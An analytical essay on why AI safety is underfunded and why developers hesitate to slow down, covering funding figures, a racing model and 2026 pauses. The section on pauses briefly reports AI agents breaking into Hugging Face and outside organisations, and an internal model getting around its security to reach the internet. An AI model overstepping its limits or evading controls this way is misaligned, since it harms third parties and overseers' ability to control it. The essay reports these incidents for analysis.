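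The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that much of what we value depends on humanity surviving us. He asked readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. A purely selfish person shouldn't mind, but Scheffler thought that most of us would be horrified and would lose interest in much of what we now do. Cancer research would seem pointless if nobody would be around to use the cure, and writing a history or reforming a constitution might seem pointless too.

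Grief for the people we love might explain this reaction, so Scheffler considered another case, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everybody has become infertile and humanity will die out without anyone dying early. He expected much the same despair. People carry on with their projects although they know that they will die, but they might give them up if they knew that humanity would end with them. He concluded that in some ways the existence of strangers after our deaths matters more to us than our own survival.

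This is a prediction about how people would feel, and it may be wrong. Harry Frankfurt, replying in the same book, thought that things like friendship and music would keep much of their value. Most projects also need only a few more generations, so Scheffler's argument gives us a stake in the next century or two, but not obviously in the next million years. It also gives a strictly selfish person a reason to believe that humanity will continue, but not necessarily a reason to protect it, because if the asteroid took her by surprise, she would still have enjoyed her work to the end.

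Even if Scheffler is right, each person can still leave others to protect the future, because everybody's projects depend on the same one. If a stake in that future doubled what the $34 billion programme is worth to each citizen, her own $100 would still buy her less than a thousandth of a cent of benefit.

### If advanced AI arrives within decades

Forecasts for AI suggest that the danger is less remote than much of the discussion of later generations assumes. In July 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus estimated that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) used a stricter definition, which requires the system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree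 that such a system existed before 2100, and put the date, if it happens, at 2050.

Most people now living would see either date. Even if 80 million people died every year from now on, fewer than two billion of today's eight billion would be dead by 2050. At a 5% discount rate, a benefit in 2032 keeps about three quarters of its value, though one in 2050 keeps less than a third. If these forecasts are roughly right, someone who neglects the danger from AI can't usually excuse herself by saying that it concerns only her descendants. (The worst harm might still come long after the systems do, for instance if people lost control of them gradually.)

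The unborn would still lose from a catastrophe, and nobody would have counted their loss. How much counting it would add to the value of reducing the risk depends on how many people would have been born. An American government that counted everyone alive equally would value a given cut in the risk about 24 times as highly as one that counted only Americans. Counting the unborn as well would multiply that value by about four if 25 billion people are yet to come, as demographers estimate, and by more than a million if Bostrom's figure is right. On the demographers' estimate, ignoring foreigners is a bigger obstacle to adequate spending than ignoring the unborn.

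The conflict between the living and later generations over delaying advanced AI also depends on short timelines. If the technology were two centuries away, nobody alive could hope to benefit from it, so nobody would have a selfish reason to hurry. The sooner it can arrive, the more the living and later generations agree about paying for safety, though they may also disagree more about delay.

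## Who pays for AI safety now

If self-interested people leave shared protection to others, AI safety should get little money compared with AI development, and the shortage should be worst for work whose results anyone can use. Money is the easiest part of the effort to count, but even the best figures for 2025 and 2026 are rough.

### What donors, governments and companies spend

The largest independent funder is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to AI safety research, security and training new people in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, more than it had given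 to the field in all the years up to 2023, a total that Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* puts at $330 million.

Grantees will spend a good deal less in 2026 than donors promise them that year, because some of the grants cover more than one year. One gives Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, more than $70 million over two years, and another gives Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, $68 million over three years.

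Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen funders, including Manifund, a platform for charitable projects. The bulletin's figures below are as of 1 November 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | 18 |
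| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | 12 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | 10 |
| Seven others | $32 million | $138 million | 11 |
| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion | 140 |

Manifund warns that many of the numbers are best guesses and that some money appears twice, because some funders give to others on the list. The entries also differ in scope. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than Coefficient Giving's own because it includes a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. The figure for the Survival and Flourishing Fund covers all its grants, although *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* attributes only 86% of them to AI. The least certain large entry is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. It was finalising more than $130 million of grants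 in June but still hadn't published a list of them by November. Even allowing generously for these problems, giving has probably more than doubled in a year.

Governments spend much less. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced AI models, received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts this year's funding at about $15 million by including half of a two-year loan. It reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. That implies a British budget of roughly $60 million to $90 million, depending on whether the comparison includes the loan, and about 30 times as much funding per inhabitant as in the United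 States. Other government bodies, such as the US defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation, fund university research on controlling AI systems, with awards of about $1.5 million each.

The companies' own spending is the largest unknown. S&P Global (2026) put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $44 billion in mid-May. If Anthropic spent a hypothetical 5% of that on safety, the sum would be $2.2 billion, more than all thirteen funders combined expected to give. A company's total would also depend heavily on what it counted, such as whether it included the engineers who stop a chatbot from insulting customers.

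AI development gets far more money than safety. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Financial Times count reported by Tom's Hardware. That is roughly 370 times the amount expected from the thirteen funders and two government institutes combined. S&P Global reports that companies building generative AI applications raised $217.7 billion in the first half of 2026, about twice as much as in all of 2025.

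Whether safety is underfunded depends on how much good another dollar would do, not on the ratio. Estimates of that benefit differ greatly. Shulman and Thornley's programme included at most $10 billion for AI over ten years, or $1 billion a year, which donors' commitments now exceed. Jones's simple estimate of what a selfish population should spend, read as a ten-year total, comes to about $34 billion a year for the United States alone. Funding from sources other than the companies falls far short of that.

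### Safety that pays its maker

A company that stops its coding assistant from deleting customers' files will sell more subscriptions and avoid lawsuits and embarrassing headlines. This is *private* safety work, meaning most of the benefit goes to the company that does it. *Shared* safety work mainly benefits rivals and the public. Examples include a published method for detecting deception, a test that any developer can run, and a study of how terrorists might misuse AI.

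A selfish company would pay $10 million for a reliability fix that brings in $30 million of contracts. It would not pay $10 million for a study of how AI systems might escape human control if the study were worth $100 million to everyone together but only $5 million to the company, mostly through its reputation. Yet the study would be a much better investment for society. We should therefore expect a shortage of shared work, but this argument gives no reason to expect one in private work. A developer could make its products as reliable as its customers want while the world still had far too little research on losing control of AI.

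Much safety work benefits both the company that pays for it and the public. Guarding a model against theft protects the company's property and keeps the model away from criminals. Companies also publish some safety research that rivals can use. Even a selfish firm has reason to do this if publication attracts good researchers or impresses regulators.

Companies have openly paid only small sums for shared safety work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, set up an AI Safety Fund of just over $10 million in October 2023. According to Manifund, the fund announced its latest grantees in December 2025 and now appears to be winding down. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund run by Britain's AI Security Institute. With contributions from Microsoft and others, the Alignment Project totals just over £27 million (about $36 million), according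 to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

Nvidia has promised computing power valued at $250 million over five years for British research on the safety of AI agents. But Nvidia sells the chips that such research runs on, and giving away computing power costs it less than giving the same amount in cash. Mercor, which supplies human experts to AI developers, has set aside $5 million for safety research. Its awards can pay for the time of experts on its own platform, and start-ups may apply only if they don't sell AI training data, which would exclude its competitors. These gifts may do plenty of good, but a company doesn't have to be very unselfish to make them.

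The Survival and Flourishing Fund offers a prize of between $5 million and $20 million for starting inspections in which rival AI laboratories check one another's security. The need for a prize suggests that the laboratories don't have enough reason of their own to start them.

Companies' planning looks weak as well. In summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven companies on their preparation against existential risk, using criteria that included support for outside safety research. Anthropic got a D, Google DeepMind a D-minus, and the other five an F (reproduced in Grey and Segerie, *The AI Risk Spectrum*, 2025). The grades are more than a year old, though, and they assess strategies and research rather than budgets.

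This evidence fits the prediction but doesn't properly test it. Philanthropists look for work that nobody else will fund, so they would pay for shared research even if companies were also paying for a lot of it. A proper test would need the companies' safety budgets, divided into private and shared work, and an estimate of what more of each would achieve.

### Why a few donors supply most of the money

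Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the 2025 total in Manifund's table and 54% of the total expected for 2026. Moskovitz has a larger role than these percentages suggest, because in 2026 he also provided $29 million of the $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provided the rest. The same names recur among grantees' supporters. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, which announced commitments to the research group FAR.AI, lists Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Frontier Model Forum's fund among its principal backers.

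Coefficient Giving has been trying to widen its donor base. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it directed over $200 million that year from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, more than twice as much as the year before. But that figure covers all its causes, including global health, and it spent over $1 billion on them altogether.

This concentration is close to Andreoni's result that only the richest person gives, but the theory behind that result doesn't explain why the richest givers give so much. Suppose a donor spends $500 million a year on himself and values his life at 180 years of consumption, as the average American does in Jones's model. His life would then be worth $90 billion to him, and a $1 billion gift would make sense for selfish reasons only if it cut his own risk of death by at least 1.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley assumed that their entire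 $400 billion programme would cut the risk of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The donor might value his life more highly, since another million means little to someone with billions, so the calculation doesn't rule out a selfish motive.

These donors' other spending is better evidence of their motives. Coefficient Giving is also expanding its work on global health and farm animal welfare, which does nothing to protect Moskovitz from AI. When it invests in AI safety companies, it gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that it has no financial interest in the policies it promotes. Donors who do this are probably not funding AI safety to save their own lives. The OpenAI Foundation's motives are harder to judge, because a safer and more trusted OpenAI would benefit the foundation's own holdings.

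Such giving counts against psychological egoism but fits Kavka's predominant egoism, since most people leave the work to others. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that nearly all the big funders had been involved for a long time. AI had become far more prominent, but people newly convinced of the danger hadn't yet given much money.

Large private gifts could also lead governments to spend less on AI safety. CAISI's budget stayed at $10 million for three years while Coefficient Giving's commitments grew about sixfold, which is consistent with displacement. But Britain spends far more than the US, even though it could rely on the same donors' research. FedScoop and Transformer describe budget rules, recruitment and White House politics as the obstacles to a larger CAISI, and these have little to do with philanthropy.

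Donors also pay people to ask for more public spending. Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI* calls governments under-resourced and advises philanthropists to help improve government capacity. Coefficient Giving recently hired someone to lead its AI policy work in Washington. It is also the main funder of Transformer, whose article favours a stronger CAISI, so the article may not be impartial. In Britain, the Alignment Project pools public and private money. So far, donors seem more likely to have increased public spending than reduced it, although this could change if a government began to fund the same laboratories on a large scale.

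### Disbelief in the risk

Someone who thinks advanced AI is harmless would vote against a $100 tax for safety, whereas a free rider should support it. A survey could separate the two by asking about both voluntary gifts and a tax. For the answers to be useful, respondents would have to be told how much the risk would fall and believe that everyone else would pay the tax too. The answers would still be hypothetical, so respondents could overstate what they would pay.

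Donors' beliefs about AI clearly affect their giving. Coefficient Giving says it sped up its giving partly because many experts, and its own head of AI grantmaking, now expect transformative AI sooner. Disbelief in Congress is not an obvious explanation for CAISI's small budget, though. The House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to give the centre a basis in law, and senior members of both parties want it to have more money, as does Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser. They may be thinking of hacking rather than extinction, but they accept that the centre's testing is worth funding.

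### A shortage of projects and people

Money may also be plentiful while good uses for it are scarce. Coefficient Giving reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its main limit is its own staff time. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a spring 2026 post by one of its grantmakers, claimed that dozens of philanthropists hoped to deploy tens of billions of dollars over the next several years. According to the post, a new colleague would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, money that would otherwise usually sit in an account for another year. The post was a job advertisement, so the grantmaker had reason to stress the shortage, but other funders are slow too. Schmidt Sciences closed two calls for AI safety proposals in May 2026, with decisions due that summer, and had announced no winners by November.

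A commenter who had helped allocate grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund was puzzled by the post, because he could immediately name five organisations that could each make good use of another $10 million. The grantmaker replied that some groups wanted money from other sources, that some extra spending would be useful but not useful enough, and that some groups were waiting for staff to examine their plans. The commenter's view is supported by a small 2026 grant round run by a new programme called grantmaking.ai, which received 581 applications. Its reviewers endorsed 91, but its $1 million paid for only 33. So some small projects that reviewers liked were short of money while large donors were struggling to spend theirs.

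Campos and Schiff explain why it is hard to choose which projects to fund. Nobody can learn from past extinctions, and if no disaster happens, it is difficult to tell which grant prevented it. A grant may even do harm. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and critics think this helped speed up the dangerous technology. Defenders of the grant answer that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some influence over safety. A careful donor could hesitate over such a choice for entirely unselfish reasons.

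Free riding partly causes the shortage of researchers, so the shortage can't fully replace it as an explanation. AI companies can pay high salaries because they keep much of what their researchers earn for them. Kratsios told Congress that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector, and Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to budget for higher pay. If safety work whose benefits are shared had been as profitable as building better models, more people would have trained for it years ago. More money now will draw some people into safety work, but it can't immediately produce experienced researchers or managers.

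### Slow governments

The bill before the House would give CAISI $20 million a year. Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million. FedScoop reports that he proposed that sum and then withdrew it because nobody could yet know the right figure. Transformer instead attributes the lower figure to a procedural rule that capped the bill at $20 million.

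Free riding between countries doesn't explain this well. The United States has about five times as many people to protect as Britain, so it should have more reason to pay. It does benefit from Britain's efforts. The safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list vulnerabilities found by the British institute, but none found by CAISI. Yet there is little sign that American officials kept CAISI small because they were counting on Britain. In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, even though continuing to publish them would have cost almost nothing.

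Governments also pay for other kinds of AI research whose benefits spread abroad. In July, the American government pledged $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research (Kovac 2026). Britain's public research funder has committed £1.6 billion directly to AI over four years, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. That is about £400 million a year, several times the AI Security Institute's budget. Ministers presumably expect this research to bring growth at home, which makes it partly a private good for the country that pays.

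The cost to taxpayers is too small to explain much of the reluctance to fund AI safety. Even $100 million a year for CAISI would cost each American only about 30 cents a year. A selfish voter would hardly notice that, but she also has almost no reason to campaign for the funding, so CAISI's budget depends heavily on the few people who take an interest.

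## Why AI companies and governments hesitate to slow down alone

A bigger CAISI would cost each taxpayer very little, but a company that holds back an AI system can lose billions. Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $40 billion postpones its next model by three months. If customers worth 5% of that revenue move to rivals for a year, the developer loses $2 billion, and the rivals gain most of it. Any reduction in risk from the delay benefits everyone alive, including the rivals' owners.

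So far the problem is the same as with the $34 billion programme, but the cost is much larger. However, a citizen who sends in her $100 may only waste it, whereas a careful developer that stops might increase the danger. Suppose its system would have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the next company's would have a 4% chance. If the careful company stops and the other takes its place, the risk doubles. Even an altruist would then have a reason to carry on, so reluctance to stop isn't by itself evidence of selfishness. But this argument is also convenient for companies that want to continue, and if five of them each carry on because they think they are the most careful, at least four are wrong.

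A company can slow down a little or a lot. It can delay training, withhold a finished model, or move engineers from improving its systems to securing them. If it delays by three months when its nearest rival is four months behind, it stays ahead. How much a developer can slow down without being overtaken therefore depends on the size of its lead.

### A race to build the first system

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined n teams competing to build the first powerful AI system. Chance gives each team a capability, c, somewhere between 0 and μ (mu). Each team then chooses how careful to be, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

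c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Nobody else's precautions matter.

The higher μ is, the more skill counts relative to recklessness. When μ is close to zero, skill hardly matters, and every team drops all its precautions.

In this model, a team's payoff is 1 if its own system works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's system works, where e measures the *enmity* between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Safety's only drawback is that it slows a team down, so all the danger comes from competition, and teams that could make binding agreements would all choose complete safety.

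The simplest case is the one in which everybody knows how capable everybody else is. Suppose the leader chooses a safety level s. The runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s minus the leader's lead, so overtaking is worth s − lead. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The runner-up therefore holds back as long as

s ≤ lead / e

and the leader chooses the highest safety level that satisfies this. If its lead is 0.3 and enmity is 1, it takes a 70% risk of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, it takes a 40% risk.

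When teams know less, they choose as follows, with complete safety as the upper limit.

- If nobody knows any team's capability, including its own, every team chooses μ / (e × n).
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses c / (e × (n − 1) + 1), so weaker teams take bigger risks.

The formula for the case of complete ignorance comes from balancing two effects. Cutting safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning is worth s × e more to the team than losing to an equally careful rival. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut only adds danger.

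The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 2, according to the paper's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The most capable team wins in every version, as it would if all the teams were completely safe, but no team can stop taking risks on its own.

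More enmity always makes a disaster more likely, and adding teams usually does too. Knowing more about capabilities can also raise the risk. Two teams that know nothing about either team's capabilities choose complete safety, but if they learn them, the leader sometimes finds a rival close behind and cuts its precautions to stay ahead. AI companies can test one another's products, so they have a fair idea of who is ahead and are probably closest to the last column.

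In some cases, though, more information or more teams lowers the danger. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and μ at 1, the danger is lower when everyone knows all the capabilities (42%) than when each team knows only its own (56%). If μ is 4 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the danger from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

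The percentages are not forecasts, since nobody can measure μ or e. One of the formulas also gives an odd result when each of two teams knows only its own capability and μ is 1. It puts the chance of disaster at one in three even when enmity is zero, although teams that don't care who wins could all choose complete safety, and none would gain by doing anything else. The most serious limitation is that the model has a single race with a single winner, so nobody can see a small accident and become more careful.

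### When companies have reason to cooperate

Being first may matter less than the model assumes. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that companies which enter a market late can copy the front-runner's research, learn what customers want and find out what regulators will allow. Some studies have found that these advantages often outweigh those of being first. AI development may also have no end point, in which case companies compete to stay ahead. They would still have a reason to hurry, but a company that fell behind could hope to catch up.

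Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, list five conditions that make companies more likely to develop AI carefully in the expectation that others will too. To see how these conditions interact, suppose two companies each choose to be careful or hasty, with invented payoffs. Each gets 10 if both are careful and 4 if both are hasty. If only one is careful, it gets 2 and the other gets 12. Each company then does better by being hasty whatever the other does, so trusting the other to be careful gives it no reason to be careful itself.

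Now suppose that a hasty company gets only 8 when its rival is careful. Care is then the best response to care, and haste to haste. If a company thinks its rival will be careful with probability p, it should be careful too when

10p + 2(1 − p) > 8p + 4(1 − p)

which holds if p is above one half. The first of the five conditions is high trust, which means a high p. The others are a large gain when both are careful (the 10), a small loss for a company that is careful alone (the 2), a small gain from exploiting a careful rival (the 8), and a large loss when both are hasty (the 4). If being careful alone paid 3 instead of 2, a p of one third would be enough.

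Companies can change several of these numbers, but first they need to know which situation they are in. If the hasty company gets 12, only an outside penalty or reward will help. If it gets 8, two companies that would both prefer to be careful may still rush because each misjudges the other.

Askell and colleagues mostly treat companies as though they cared only about profit, because this is the worst case for safety. They don't find this assumption plausible, since people run companies and most people care whether they harm others. They also warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. In the example, a manager who thinks her rivals care only about money will put p near zero and cut corners, which gives her rivals reason to think the same of her.

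### Building a system that one fears

AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) explains why a developer might not stop even if it thought its system might kill everybody, which would seem a reason to stop whatever its rivals did. In its example, someone is deciding whether to deploy the largest AI model yet built. She thinks there is a 1% chance that this model is the one that becomes a threat to humanity. She values the future of humanity a lot, but not ten times as much as her career, and calling off the project would be a huge setback.

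The figure of ten is correct if calling off the project would take away a tenth of what her career is worth to her, because a 1% chance of losing something ten times as valuable as her career is an equal expected loss. If cancelling would end her career, she would have to value humanity's future a hundred times as much as her career before she stopped.

Rivals give her even less reason to stop. If she is 90% sure that another company would soon deploy an equally dangerous model, stopping prevents only a tenth of the risk, or 0.1 percentage points. Even if cancelling meant giving up only a tenth of her career, she would then stop only if she valued humanity's future at least a hundred times as much as her career. AI Impacts adds that many dangerous choices would be less dramatic than this one. A client who pays an AI lawyer $100 instead of paying a human $10,000 may believe that such systems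 are gradually taking power away from people, but one client's choice adds very little to that.

Much of this depends on the harm being unlikely or distant. If the developer thought there was a 50% chance of disaster within a year, concern for her own life would be enough to make her stop, unless she was sure a rival would go ahead anyway.

### Pledges and pauses in 2026

Companies' conduct in 2026 gives some evidence of how much restraint they will accept alone. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes the leading developers' safety policies as containing firm commitments to halt or withhold deployment if the required safeguards are missing. That description soon became outdated for Anthropic. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped its pledge in February to pause development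 without adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the race model, too, a leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. But a company that sincerely thought its rivals were more reckless would want the same exception, so the revision is consistent with both selfish and unselfish motives.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June. By this account, Anthropic acted alone, and Amodei thought the delay had probably lost it "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

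The summer's pauses followed accidents. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic's models had breached three outside organisations during tests. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Neither company waited for its rivals to do the same, but self-interest explains these pauses well enough. A company whose software attacks outside organisations can expect lawsuits and investigations, and may lose customers.

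*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) summarises the three steps Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September. AI companies should admit independent evaluators with nearly the same access as employees, democratic governments and industry should jointly govern the pace of development, and the United States should seek coordination with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. Anthropic committed to taking only the first step on its own. Admitting evaluators takes some staff time and reduces a company's secrecy, whereas slowing down could make it lose its position. A company facing the dilemma would divide its promises in much this way, because it would want others to join it in taking the larger risk.

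Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei. He said that focusing on safety would have a downside but would be worth it to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026). This reason is partly commercial, since OpenAI benefits from public confidence. At a staff meeting, Altman had already discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals (Siddiqui, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026). OpenAI was then so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, and a company loses less by pausing when it can't serve all its customers anyway.

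Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). President Trump was sceptical of any slowdown. On 29 September, he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and a company could adopt all three measures without delaying any model's training by even a day, so signing it is weak evidence that the signatories are willing to make sacrifices.

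The same month, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around its security and gained unauthorised internet access (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). OpenAI later said in *People must remain in control of the future* that the delay had really hurt its competitive position. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, also reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model that hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Both decisions were expensive, but few customers would want an agent that ignores its instructions.

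### A delay without an accident

Anthropic's decision to delay its next model, which Amodei explained on 30 November, is harder to attribute to selfishness alone. The company moved the start of pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay, and that six weeks is very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports that dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and related work, that more than 100 others are to follow, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if its safeguards aren't good enough by January.

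Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check any of this. The company alone knew the original date, and it alone will decide when its safeguards are ready. It also kept releasing products in the meantime, and its shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement. (They joined a major stock index the same day, so the essay may have had little to do with it.)

The delay probably happened, because Anthropic had already disclosed it in October in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Anthropic warned investors there that safety measures could slow it relative to competitors and cost it revenue. It also said the delay was meant to protect the model from theft, which is as much in Anthropic's interest as in the public's. Six weeks is less than the lead a company might typically have, so Anthropic could expect to keep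 some of its lead.

Amodei also describes a way restraint can help a company recruit. He says many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and compares it to Adam Smith's invisible hand. If he is right, a selfish company has a reason to be somewhat more careful than its rivals, because skilled engineers are scarce and some of them care about safety. The incentive is limited, though, because engineers and customers are also drawn to the company with the best model.

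Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also criticises the strategy for speeding up the race to superintelligence. In the race model, a careful team that improves its own capability may gain a lead that lets it put more effort into safety. If it only catches up with the leader, it makes the race closer and more dangerous.

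Companies slowed down alone several times during the year, contrary to the simplest prediction, that nobody would. But the longest of these delays lasted about four months, most followed an accident, and no company clearly lost its place among the leaders as a result.

### Whether developers bear enough of the danger themselves

Some people deny that there is a dilemma. They argue that those who run AI companies would die in a catastrophe like everyone else and would become very rich if things went well. Their private interest therefore already includes much of what matters to everyone, and they have no reason to run risks that humanity as a whole would refuse. On this view, they continue developing AI because they think the danger is small or the benefits for people alive now are large, and a binding agreement wouldn't change their minds.

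It is true that they share the danger, but their share is tiny. Suppose a chief executive spends $20 million a year and would lose $100 million by pausing. At Jones's rate of 180 years of consumption, her life is worth $3.6 billion to her. A pause that lowered everyone's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points would then be worth $3.6 million to her and $3.4 trillion to Americans as a whole. She should refuse to pause unless it lowered her own risk by at least 2.8 points. (As with the big donors, great wealth may make her more willing, but the gap is enormous.)

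The race model produces a similar result even when every team cares mostly about survival. At an enmity of 0.1, a team values living in a world where a rival succeeds nine tenths as much as succeeding itself. With five teams, μ at 2 and everyone's capabilities known, the chance of disaster is then 12%, compared with 67% at an enmity of 1. The teams could have avoided even the 12% risk if they had been able to bind one another.

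The objection also predicts that if companies would really prefer that everyone slowed down, they will lobby for rules that slow everyone down, while moving as fast as they can until such rules exist. People who doubted the dilemma could once point out that companies weren't doing this, but by September 2026 companies had started to. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) titled their report for Axios *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, and in November Amodei called for a federal law that would limit how fast companies can use new models to build better ones.

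According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, because competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking the law against cartels. A company would have little reason to ask if its private interest already favoured the right pace. The law may make the dilemma worse by discouraging companies from making a deal.

The lobbying could have other motives. Critics accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that protect it from smaller competitors. UA.News also cites the journalist Reed Albergotti, who thinks slowing down suits the companies financially because each new advance costs much more than the last. If Albergotti is right, the companies still face a collective action problem, though they hope to gain money rather than safety. Not everyone in the industry shares that interest, and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of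 Nvidia, disagrees that the industry should slow down.

Disagreement about the facts still explains part of what happened. Zuckerberg and Trump may think the danger is small, in which case they would oppose a slowdown even if every rival accepted one.

### States that slow down alone

The objection is stronger for a large state than for a company, because the state gains enough from a safer world to act without waiting for others to contribute. Fear that another state would take its place might still stop it, because then the pause might not lower the risk at all.

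Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He says the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. The United States could use some of that lead to be more cautious without falling behind. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that this wouldn't be enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, so it probably requires a deal with China.

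Lifland nevertheless wants the United States to pause first. A pause would gain some time and show China that the United States was serious. If China still kept racing, the United States could resume development as slowly as it could without losing. But the value of a pause depends partly on China's response. If China doubted American sincerity, or saw a chance to catch up, the United States would lose part of its lead without getting China to slow down.

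States sometimes accept a competitive disadvantage without any agreement with other states. Assadi notes in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably make them less competitive. But he also describes how competition spread farming across the world. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but the same land could feed more of them, so they tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to leave, die or take up farming. A country can tolerate expensive energy for decades if its neighbours don't threaten it. A government that expects advanced AI to determine who dominates the world will see its own position as closer to that of the hunter-gatherers.

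Some critics argue that governments will restrain technology too much. A politician who restricts AI gets the credit at home, while people everywhere lose the medicines and cheaper goods that AI would have brought. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so if the benefits of AI spread evenly, foreigners would bear about 96% of the loss from an American delay.

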